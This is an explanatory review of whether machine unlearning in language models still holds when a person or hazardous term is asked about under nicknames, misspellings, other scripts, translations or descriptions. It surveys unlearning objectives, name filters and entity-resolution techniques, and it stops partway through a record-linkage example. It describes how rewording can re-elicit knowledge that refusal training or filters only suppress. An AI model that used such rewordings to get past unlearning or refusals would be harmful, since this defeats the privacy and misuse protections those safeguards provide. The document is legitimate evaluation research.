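# Does Machine Unlearning of a Person or Hazardous Term Hold Under Other Names and Wordings?

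## What it means for a model to forget a person or a subject

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the material may be facts about a private person, the text of a copyrighted novel or technical knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. Training a new model without that material is usually far too expensive, so most methods alter the existing model, often with a short round of further training.

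Whether unlearning has worked can depend on how the question is phrased. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the novelist Stephen King. After unlearning, the model in the example replies that it does not know when asked who wrote *The Shining*, but replies "Stephen King" when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Both questions are about the same book, and an evaluator who asked only the first would have recorded a success.

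The *target* of unlearning is the person, event or subject that the model should forget, in this case King. The *forget set* contains the texts or questions that researchers use to train or test the forgetting, such as "Who wrote The Shining?" with its answer. The *retain set* contains texts or questions on which the model should behave as before, such as "Who wrote 1984?". The *original model* is the model before unlearning, which serves as the baseline. A wrong answer after unlearning is evidence of forgetting only if the original model could answer correctly, so Shah and colleagues test only facts that the original model could state.

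Much of the research on unlearning has one of two motives. The first is to erase personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete data about them, and many machine-learning researchers take this right to extend to models trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), specialists in machine learning, law and policy, point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this interpretation is still disputed. The second motive is to reduce misuse. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users have found prompts that get past the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer, because even a user who got past the refusal could not obtain hazardous knowledge that the model lacked. This argument holds only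 if the model has lost the knowledge under every wording a user might try.

Much of the published evidence comes from four test sets. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first teach this material to a model and then try to remove part of it. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets 200 famous people about whom language models already hold much knowledge. WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), introduced in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses people with Wikipedia pages and tests whether the model keeps the other facts on those pages. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

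Experiments on invented people are cleaner because the rest of the training data doesn't mention them. But they may also make unlearning methods look more effective than they are. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* that people added to a model in a later round of training are easier to remove than people the model learned about in its original training.

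### Three goals under one name

The oldest goal of unlearning is to remove the influence of particular training data, and the standard of success is a model retrained from scratch without those data. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, gives a condition that amounts to U(y | x) ≈ R(y | x), meaning that the unlearned model U should give answer y to prompt x with about the same probability as the retrained model R. The condition is stated for prompts and answers in the training data, so read literally, it does not cover wordings of a question that never appeared there.

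Developers can rarely afford to build R for a large model. Maini and colleagues avoid the expense by working at a small scale. They train one model on all the invented authors and another on all except those in the forget set, then test whether unlearning makes the first model resemble the second.

Even a model that perfectly matched the retrained model might still output what it was meant to forget. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model retrained without a particular phone number might still generate it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. They also discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. Its training data did include personal photographs that showed the character, and the model could still draw him. Similarly, searching training text for one name would miss pages that use only a nickname or a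 job title. Jin and colleagues compare finding every source of a fact to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Removing knowledge about a target is a different goal from removing documents, because one document usually holds facts about several things and one fact often appears in several documents. Liu and colleagues use the example of Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau, in Holstein. They want the unlearned model to lose the documents' facts about Wattenbach but still place Rantzau in Holstein. If the model were retrained without Wattenbach's Wikipedia page, it might still pick up his birthplace from another page, and it might lose the location of Rantzau if no other page gave it.

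A birthplace is the same fact in any wording, so this kind of forgetting has to hold across wordings. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) says unlearning should target the underlying information, not just its surface form. *LACUNA* (2026) includes success on unseen paraphrases in its criteria for unlearning, along with success on the forget set, unchanged behaviour on the retain set and less computation than retraining.

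In practice, nobody can write down everything a model holds about a real person, so developers have to work from a sample. Ma and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation. They had a model write 20 question-and-answer pairs about a TOFU author, keeping only questions that contained the author's name, and used those pairs to train it to forget the author. For comparison, they used the complete set of 20 pairs from which the model had learned about the author. With one of the strongest algorithms in the study, a statistical score for how thoroughly the model forgot, from 0 to 1, was 0.53 with the complete set and 0.09 with the model's own sample. Most of the algorithms also scored lower with the model's sample, which suggests that forgetting does not readily spread from the forget set to other facts about the same person.

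Some methods aim only to prevent certain outputs. This approach, called suppression, makes the knowledge harder to elicit but leaves it in the model. Bogen and colleagues report that most unlearning methods for generative models work this way, and they doubt that these methods should be called unlearning. *TULIP* (2026) similarly criticizes several common training methods, which lower the probability of the unwanted words but can leave the knowledge in place. Suppression may still be enough for some purposes, such as for a publisher who cares only that a chatbot does not print pages of a novel. It would not satisfy a law that required removing the training data, and it gives weak protection against a determined user.

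### Name filters and trained refusals

A filter can suppress a name without making the model forget it. In late 2024 users of ChatGPT found that it broke off with an error message whenever it had to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user, and listed five other names with the same effect. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the models could evidently still produce them and only the consumer product blocked them.

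Some users suspected a GDPR erasure request, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI said a tool had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name for privacy protection, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. The company soon lifted that block but left the others in place.

The block also affected unrelated people. Ars Technica mentions a teacher who might want help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Another David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had spent his last years with frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the filter was connected to the professor's troubles. A filter that matches a string of letters blocks namesakes but misses answers that refer to the intended man by his office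 or his best-known book. A more sophisticated filter could detect references to the person instead, but it would need information about him. Bogen and colleagues make this point about Spiderman, arguing that a system that reliably withholds the character has to contain something that recognises him.

Training a model to refuse looks closer to forgetting, since it changes the model's parameters, the numerical settings that hold what it has learned. Jin and colleagues tried this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They had the model write questions about a target person, replaced its answers with "I do not know the answer" and trained it on the result. The model learned to decline questions about the person but still completed sentences about them. On a measure of how much of the correct answer appears in the output, its average score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions,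 but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on sentences from the person's Wikipedia page with a fact blanked out.

Ma and colleagues found a similar gap by looking at probabilities as well as answers. After refusal training on the complete record of an invented author, the overlap score between their model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.01. Yet the model still assigned the correct answers a length-adjusted probability of 0.35, down from 0.99, and picked a correct answer from a set of otherwise false ones 51.5% of the time, down from 65.5%. A method that directly lowers the probability of the correct answers reduced that last figure to 22.5% but did more harm to the model's other knowledge. This suggests that refusal training mostly made the model more likely to reply "I don't know".

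Maini and colleagues point out that if a model abstains whenever a person's name comes up, an outsider cannot tell from the abstention whether the information is gone. A correct answer to a reworded question is more informative, but the model may have inferred it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a model public details about someone whose data its developers have removed. The model combines these details with what it has learned about similar people and correctly infers the person's state of health. So a correct answer is strong evidence of remaining knowledge only when the question does not give the fact away and the model is unlikely to have guessed it.

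A model that passes a test under many wordings may still not have fully forgotten the person or subject. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model whose outputs and internal representations match those of a model trained without the forget set, and treats this as an unsolved problem for large models. Testing with reworded questions can reveal that a model falls short of this standard but can't establish that it meets it.

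### The kinds of rewording

A question can change its wording in several ways and still concern the same target or the same fact.

| Kind of rewording | What changes | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname | A popular name or pen name replaces the usual one | "the King of Horror" for Stephen King |
| Spelling | The letters of the name vary | "Steven King" |
| Transliteration | The name moves into another script | "Стивен Кинг" |
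| Translation | The whole question moves into another language | "Qui est l'épouse de Stephen King ?" |
| Synonym | Another term for the same subject replaces the usual one | "ascorbic acid" for "vitamin C" |
| Paraphrase | The question asks for the same fact in different words | "To whom is Stephen King married?" for "Who is Stephen King's spouse?" |
| Description | Attributes identify the target and no name appears | "the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance" |

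An alias is another name for the same target, such as a nickname, transliteration or synonym. A paraphrase may keep the usual name and change all the wording around it, while a description leaves the name out. Real questions often combine several of these changes. For example, a Russian reader who asks about King will probably use both another language and another script.

Jin and colleagues classify aliases and questions in French, German and Spanish as adversarial attacks, along with role play and commands that press the model to answer. That label fits attempts to extract hidden information, but many people will use a nickname or write in Spanish without that aim. A model that forgets a person only when the question is in English and uses their full name would fail in ordinary use.

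## How unlearning training can tie forgetting to particular words

Whether forgetting a subject under one name carries over to another name depends on how the model uses a name to retrieve what it knows about the subject, and on which part of that process the training changes.

### From a name to a subject

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A common word is often a single token, but an unusual name may be split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

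Small differences in how a name is written can change its tokens. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, point out that Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer represents "Harry" in two ways, depending on whether a space comes before it. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) note in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* that if a tokenizer splits one word in two different ways, the model receives entirely different vectors. So "Steven King" shares only some of its tokens with "Stephen King", and "Стивен Кинг" shares none with either.

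These differences can shrink inside the model. A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector for the token at position i after layer ℓ. The term a(i, ℓ) comes from attention, which brings in information from that token and earlier ones. The term m(i, ℓ) comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time.

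A model's early layers combine the tokens of a split word. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the last token draws heavily on the earlier ones in the first two or three layers, and feed-forward networks then retrieve a representation of the whole word. Something similar happens with longer names, such as the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle that *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) uses as an example. The model processes text from left to right, so it cannot connect "Space" with Seattle until it reaches "Needle". This may be why information about a subject tends to gather at the last token of its name.

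Geva and colleagues traced what happens next in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple"). At each layer, they took the vector for the last token of the subject's name and listed its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items. In the upper layers, nearly half of these items also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not counting common words. Switching off a run of early feed-forward networks in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. This suggests that the early feed-forward networks supply most of the subject's attributes.

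Attention in the upper layers then picks out the requested attribute. When Geva and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. They acknowledge that their way of translating vectors into words is approximate. The last token of a name may not hold all the information about it, since *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that an average over all the name's tokens often identifies the name better.

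This process allows several names to lead to the same knowledge. If "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" produce similar vectors at their last tokens, later layers can retrieve the footballer's attributes from either. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how similar such vectors are in five models. They took sentences that mentioned the same person, team or place under various names and checked whether the vectors formed a cluster separate from those of other subjects. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, their summary clustering score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers.

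The clusters were weaker when the names had few letters in common. Sakata and colleagues give the example of Saski Baskonia, a Spanish basketball team also known as Taugrés. For names this dissimilar, the model's clustering score was only about 0.5. This score may overstate how closely the model links the names themselves, because the surrounding sentence can also help identify a team.

Models' answers to questions also show only partial sharing between names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models that had not undergone unlearning for the same facts under different names. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, such as the one from "NYT" to The New York Times. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary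 test, it answered correctly under only one of the two names in 23.7% of question pairs. The 13 models were most consistent across small spelling differences and less so across alternative names and abbreviations.

Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared in the training data of some of the models. Accuracy under a particular name depended partly on how common that name was. It often also depended on how common the subject was under all its names combined, which suggests that what a model learns under one name becomes partly available under others. They conclude that a model's knowledge of a fact depends partly, but not entirely, on the name used.

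### What the training objectives reward

Most unlearning methods adjust the model's parameters, written θ, to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give the common form:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The first term depends on the forget set and the second on the retain set, and λ ≥ 0 sets the retain set's weight. In the formulas below, E_f and E_r are averages over the forget set and the retain set, and π_θ(y | x) is the model's probability of generating the text y after the prompt x.

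Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Instead of making the texts in the forget set more probable, it makes them less so:

L_forget(θ) = E_f[log π_θ(y | x)]

Suppose the forget set contains the question "When was Stephen King born?" with the answer "1947". The loss falls as the model becomes less likely to answer "1947" to this question. The formula doesn't include the same question about "the King of Horror", so the loss is the same whether or not the model still answers that one. The logarithm in the formula also has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss until the model produces gibberish.

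A variant called gradient difference adds a retain loss, L_retain(θ) = −E_r[log π_θ(y | x)], which rewards the model for keeping the retain texts probable. This limits the damage but does not extend the forgetting to other names. If the retain set included a passage about King that used only his nickname, the loss would even reward the model for preserving the facts in that passage.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget texts, but with a limit:

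L_forget(θ) = E_f[−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))]

Here π_ref is the probability under the original model, β is a positive number that the developer chooses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With r = π_θ/π_ref, the expression inside the average simplifies to (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), which cannot fall below zero, however improbable the answer becomes.

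NPO's updates also shrink as training proceeds. Differentiating its loss gives the gradient used in gradient ascent, with each example's contribution multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods' gradients are equal. With β = 1, the factor is about 0.02 once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value. This makes NPO more stable, but it can also mean that training nearly stops once the answer is improbable under the name in the forget set, even if it is still probable under another name.

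Refusal training replaces the answer instead of suppressing it:

L_forget(θ) = E_f[−log π_θ(y_refuse | x)]

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer questions in the forget set with a refusal, y_refuse. This lowers the total probability of all other replies, but the loss does not directly penalise the correct answer. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses both replies, treating the refusal as preferred and the original answer as rejected. A model can achieve a low loss with either method by linking refusals to the name "Stephen King", to the form of the question or to anything else that the training questions have in common.

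Ye and colleagues argue that refusal training and DPO mostly change how the model responds to a format, while gradient ascent and NPO suppress particular tokens. For example, a model that no longer outputs "1947" may still choose option A in a multiple-choice question where A stands for 1947. They built a benchmark, ORT, to test for such failures.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced for hazardous knowledge, acts on the vectors inside the model instead of on its output. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its full loss as follows, with slightly different symbols:

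L(θ) = E_f[‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖²] + λ · E_r[‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²]

For a text x, h_θ(x) is the average of the token vectors at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h_0(x) is the same average in the original model. The vector u has a random direction that the developer picks once and keeps fixed, and the number c sets its length. The double bars with the exponent 2 mean the squared distance between two vectors. The first term trains the model to move its internal activity on forget texts towards one meaningless point, and the second trains it to leave its activity on retain texts where it was.

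Dang and colleagues argue that this steering makes the model less confident about which token comes next, so it produces wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that standard RMU works less well in middle and later layers. The vectors in those layers can be longer than c, in which case training fails to bring them to the target point.

RMU can tie forgetting to particular words even though it has no particular answer to suppress. Li and colleagues trained on a limited sample of texts and hoped to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge, but the first term of the loss averages only over the forget texts. If all of those texts use one name for a subject, the model can reduce the loss by reacting to that name alone, and it may process a text with a synonym almost as it did before.

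So none of these objectives requires the forgetting to extend to an alias missing from the forget set, though it may still do so. Ordinary training doesn't include every wording of a fact either, yet models learn to answer many questions absent from the training data. The parameters that process one name also process others, so a change made for one can affect the others.

### Replacing the name

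When Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, they first considered gradient ascent but saw a problem with sentences such as "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is'". Penalising the next word, "Harry", would mostly damage the model's understanding of "my name is". They also noted that if the model learned not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it would name Hermione. They wanted instead to train the model towards what it would have predicted if it had never been trained on the books.

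To estimate these predictions, they had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books from passages of the text and suggest ordinary substitutes. This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms, in which "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They replaced the terms in each passage and recorded what the original model predicted at every position. After "Harry Potter studies", for example, the model tends to predict "magic", but after a generic name it might predict "art" or "the sciences".

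They then adjusted these predictions with the help of a second copy of the model, which they had trained further on the books to strengthen its knowledge:

v_target = v_replaced − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_replaced)

Each v is a list of scores, one for every possible next token. The scores v_replaced come from the original model on the altered text, and v_reinforced from the second copy on the original text. Where the second copy gives a token a higher score, the formula lowers that token's v_replaced score by five times the difference (α = 5). The token with the highest resulting score becomes the training target. Eldan and Russinovich trained the original model to predict these targets from the unaltered text, so it learns to continue text containing "Harry Potter" as if the text were about somebody else.

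"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" considers a simpler option, giving the word "Harry" the vector of an ordinary name such as "Jon". The paper rejects it because a user could swap the names in the prompt and translate the reply back, so the knowledge would still be there under another name. It aims instead to break the link between Harry Potter and things such as magic or Hogwarts.

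The method had trouble with repeated names. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", it would train the model to predict "Jon" instead of the second "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich worked around this by leaving repeated terms out of the training and making their substitutes less probable. On 300 prompts written to draw out knowledge of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. A few leaks remained, such as naming Hogwarts when asked to list fictional schools.

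The 2024 revision by Liu and colleagues replaces the target's name but no other names in the document. To make a model forget Wilhelm Wattenbach, they change "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" to "Paul Marston was born in", using an invented or little-known name. They have the original model complete a passage about Paul Marston and record its next-token probabilities. They then transfer any probability the model gave to "Paul Marston" to "Wilhelm Wattenbach". They repeat this with 20 replacement names and average the results. Finally, they train the model on the original document to match the average by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

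Liu and colleagues justify the averaging with a causal argument. Knowledge of Wattenbach's life influences both what a text about him has already mentioned, such as his birth in 1819, and what comes next, such as the town of Rantzau. In the language of causal inference, this knowledge is a confounder, a common cause of two things. They want the probability of the next word when that influence is removed:

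p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_e p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e)

Y is the next token, X is the text so far and E is the knowledge about the target. do(X = x) means the text is set to x by intervention, so it carries no clue about E. The sum runs over the lives e that Wattenbach might have had, each weighted by its probability. Each replacement name supplies one such life, and the average over 20 names approximates the sum.

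Restoring the name and averaging both made a difference. Without the restoring step, a model trained with Donald Trump as the replacement for the actress Dany Robin gave Trump's birth name when asked for hers. Averaging keeps any single invented life from dominating the predictions, so the model makes up facts about the target less often. In the main experiments, it answered more than 90% of questions about the targets by indicating that it had no such information. But on TOFU's invented authors, a single replacement name brought the model closer to one retrained without the target's data than averaging did.

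To restore the name, Liu and colleagues have to find each mention of the target in a document. They use coreference resolution software, which links expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as a full name, a surname and "he". This helps with the forms of reference that the document contains, but not with a nickname it never uses.

The replacement step can also miss a nickname that the document does use. The original model would then receive altered text that still contains the nickname, and its predictions could include true facts about the target, which training would teach the new model to reproduce. The same could happen in the original method with any term missing from the dictionary. Even so, the training may affect more than the replaced names. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, most methods, including theirs, remained effective when aliases were used.

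### Two rival expectations

These findings support two expectations about aliases. If unlearning changes a representation that all of the target's names share, or the attributes the model retrieves from it, forgetting should extend to names that never appeared in the unlearning training. If it changes only how the model responds to particular tokens, the knowledge should remain available under other names.

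Evidence from inside models gives some support to the idea that different names for one subject share a representation, at least when the names look alike. The training objectives don't specify where in the model the change should happen, so unlearning could alter either this shared representation or the processing of particular names. RMU works best in early layers, which is also where Sakata and colleagues found that different names for one subject cluster most clearly, so it may well act on something the names share. But training can also alter the layers below, where the names are still separate.

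Researchers can test the two expectations by asking for the same fact before and after unlearning, under both the name used in training and an alias absent from it. A similar fall in accuracy under both names would suggest that unlearning changed something they share, while a fall under the trained name alone would suggest a change tied to its tokens. The original model must be able to answer under both names, which Pythia-12B could not do for David Guetta and his alias Jack Back. The result may also fall between the two, because unmodified models are more consistent across spellings than across nicknames. Forgetting may therefore carry over more readily to "Steven King" than to "the King of Horror".

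Similar falls under both names could also occur because the model has become less likely to output "1947" in any context. It would then fail to give King's year of birth under every name, but it would also fail for other people born that year. A check therefore needs questions with the same answer about other people.

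## How different names are matched to one person or thing

To check whether a model has forgotten a person under another name, researchers first need names that belong to that person. The field of entity resolution develops methods for deciding which names or records refer to the same person or thing. These methods come largely from work on public records, where clerks may spell one person's name in different ways.

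*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the usual process in four steps. Software splits each record into standard fields, such as surname and year of birth. It then groups records that might match, compares the records within each group, and merges those that refer to the same thing. Building a list of aliases for a target mainly involves the middle two steps, finding candidate names and deciding which belong to the target.

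### Collecting possible names

The easiest way to find aliases is to look them up in an existing table. Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia, lists each person or thing's main name and other names in many languages. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that ParaNames, a collection of names from Wikidata, has about 140 million names for 16.8 million entities. A table like this can connect "Pelé" with "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", which comparing spellings would not do, but it can't supply a nickname that no contributor has entered.

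Alias tables also contain errors. For *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) checked Wikidata's entries by hand to collect pairs of names for the same person, written both in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They kept 601 pairs and discarded entries with problems such as two aliases run together, a note in brackets or the same Devanagari text for both names.

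Where no table exists, researchers have to search a large file for similar names, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with file size. In the 1950s, the geneticist Howard Newcombe and his team wanted to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. That made about 3.9 billion possible pairs, and their computer could link ten records a minute. Winkler of the US Census Bureau credits Newcombe with the ideas behind modern record linkage.

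They therefore used a technique called blocking, comparing only records whose surnames had the same sound code. "Ayad" and "Ayot", for example, fell into one group. Binette and Steorts report that the project found about 98.3% of the true matches and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong. Because the software never compares names in different groups, blocking by the sound of a surname would miss a pen name.

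Newer systems often look for candidate matches by meaning. A language model turns each name or record into a vector, and the software picks out vectors that lie close together. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, notes that this places "OKC" near "Oklahoma City" but may not place the misspelling "Montegomery" near "Montgomery". A search for shared sequences of letters handles misspellings better but abbreviations worse, so Dasanaike's program, EnsembleLink, collects candidates both ways.

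A second model can then read the two records of a candidate pair together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Scale and Generation* that reading them together is consistently more accurate than comparing vectors made separately. It is also slower, because the model has to process every pair from scratch.

### Comparing spellings and sounds

The simplest measure of how differently two names are spelled is the Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance. It is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. "Stephen" becomes "Steven" in two edits, by replacing the "p" with a "v" and deleting the "h".

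Jaro-Winkler similarity was designed for matching names in the US census and runs from 0 to 1. Lankes, Kocher and colleagues (2026), in *Joining Large String Collections with Jaro-Winkler Similarity*, give its definition. It starts from the Jaro similarity, which in slightly different symbols is:

J = (1/3) · (c/a + c/b + (c − t)/c)

Here a and b are the lengths of the two names and c is the number of letters that match. Two letters match only if they are the same and their positions differ by at most half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. The number t is half the number of places where the matched letters come in a different order. If no letters match, J is 0.

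Typing errors are more common towards the end of a name, so William Winkler added a bonus for a shared beginning. If J is at least 0.7, the final score is:

JW = J + 0.1 · ℓ · (1 − J)

where ℓ is the number of letters that the names share at the start, up to four. "Stephen" and "Steven" have five matching letters in the same order, so J = (1/3) · (5/7 + 5/6 + 5/5) ≈ 0.85. The shared "Ste" raises the score to 0.89.

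Sound codes ignore most details of spelling. Soundex, which developed from a method patented in 1918, keeps the first letter of a name, drops later vowels and turns later consonants into digits. Consonants with similar sounds get the same digit, such as 1 for b, f, p and v, or 3 for d and t. The code stops after three digits. "Stephen" and "Steven" both become S315.

The measures give quite different results for some common names:

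| Pair | Levenshtein distance | Jaro-Winkler similarity | Soundex codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen, Steven | 2 | 0.89 | S315, S315 |
| Catherine, Katherine | 1 | 0.93 | C365, K365 |
| Robert, Roberta | 1 | 0.97 | R163, R163 |
| Robert, Bob | 4 | 0.50 | R163, B100 |

Dasanaike uses the names "Robert", "Roberta" and "Bob" to show the limits of comparing strings. "Robert" is closer on all three measures to "Roberta", probably a different person, than to "Bob", which may well be the same person. Any cut-off that accepts "Bob" therefore also accepts "Roberta".

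A dictionary of nicknames can match some of the different names for one person. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can identify people in anonymised text, uses one to expand "Robert" into "Rob", "Bob" and "Bobby". It then accepts any answer with a Jaro-Winkler similarity of at least 0.80 to a name on the expanded list. This catches nicknames and misspellings, but the cut-off is low enough to accept "Roberta" too. An ordinary dictionary of first names also wouldn't contain epithets such as "the King of Horror".

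A lower cut-off usually raises recall (R), the share of true matches that the method finds, but reduces precision (P), the share of accepted matches that are correct. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R).

Sound codes show a similar trade-off. *Evaluation of Phonetic Encoding Algorithms on Transcription Datasets* (Özbey, Kaplan and Kahya, 2026) compared code similarity with pronunciation similarity for 10,000 English words. Soundex scored 90.2 out of 100 for giving similar codes to words that sound alike and 88.8 for distinguishing words that don't. Its predecessor, which turns even the first letter into a digit, scored 93.9 and 79.7. Metaphone, a later code with detailed rules for English spelling, had the best overall result, with 89.4 and 93.6. The test used general vocabulary, so the ranking might differ for names. Most of these codes assume English pronunciation,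 and other languages need their own.

### Names in other scripts

A Cyrillic name and a Latin one have no characters in common, so software often converts one to the other's script before comparing them. Converting "Стивен Кинг" letter by letter gives "Stiven King", which has the same Soundex codes as the usual spelling of the novelist's name, "Stephen King", and differs from it by only three edits.

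A name can be converted to Latin script in several ways. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026), a study of Cyrillic text in AI systems, uses three official systems for Ukrainian, so a Ukrainian name can have several correct Latin spellings. The established spelling may follow none of them. When Gopal and colleagues ran their Devanagari names through five automatic systems, each reproduced the usual Latin spelling for between 0.8% and 4.5% of names. A converted name is therefore better used as a starting point for an approximate search than as an alias.

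Dasanaike measured how well such searches work on the names of people, organisations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. For each name, a program had to find the English form among 10,000 candidates. For example, it had to match the Russian entry "Мириманов, Виль Борисович" to "Vil Mirimanov" despite the different script, different word order and extra patronymic.

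Splink and fastLink, two widely used programs that compare spellings, had F1 scores of 3.7% and 5.5%. Converting the names to Latin letters and then applying Jaro-Winkler similarity raised the score to 35.0%. EnsembleLink, which also uses multilingual language models, reached 75.9%. Its precision was 85.0% and its recall was 69.5%, meaning it missed about three in ten of the correct names. In a version of the test where a fifth of the names had no correct match, it wrongly matched about a third of those.

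Chen and Zhang found similar limits with historical names from the Mongol world. Their main test had 316 pairs of names. In half of the pairs, both names belonged to the same person, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Matching by Levenshtein distance was correct for 53.2% of pairs, or 59.8% after conversion to Latin letters. Comparing the names as vectors from a multilingual language model was correct for 64.9%. The pairs deliberately included different people with similar names, so the test is harder than most lists of aliases would be.

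Language models can also judge directly whether two names belong to one person, but their answers depend on the script. Gopal and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B this question in Marathi. It recognised 35.1% of matching pairs when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 99% of non-matching pairs in each script, mostly because it nearly always answered no.

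The model's internal scores were more informative than its answers. On a smaller set of 120 matching and 120 non-matching pairs in Devanagari, its answers had an average accuracy of 52.5% across the two kinds of pair. This average rose to 87.9% when Gopal and colleagues changed the score threshold for a yes. A model may therefore hold information that connects two names even when it answers that they don't belong to the same person.

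### Weighing several clues

A name is rarely the only information available. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*, turned Newcombe's approach into a formal method for combining a name with other clues, such as a year of birth. *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023) attributes the method's lasting popularity to its simplicity, statistical optimality and ability to handle large files. Splink and fastLink both use it.

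For each field, the method uses the probability m that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and the probability u that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement adds log2(m/u) to a running total, and disagreement adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The total is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds that the records match.

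This example uses invented probabilities and two fictional records, one for Robert Ashdown and one for Bob Ashdown, both born in 1962.

| Field | Result | m | u | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.002 | log2(0.95/0.002) ≈ 8.89 |
| Given name | Differs | 0.8 | 0.01 | log2(0.2/0.99) ≈ −2.31 |
| Birth year | Agrees | 0.98 | 0.015 | log2(0.98/0.015) ≈ 6.03 |
| Total | | | | ≈ 12.6 |

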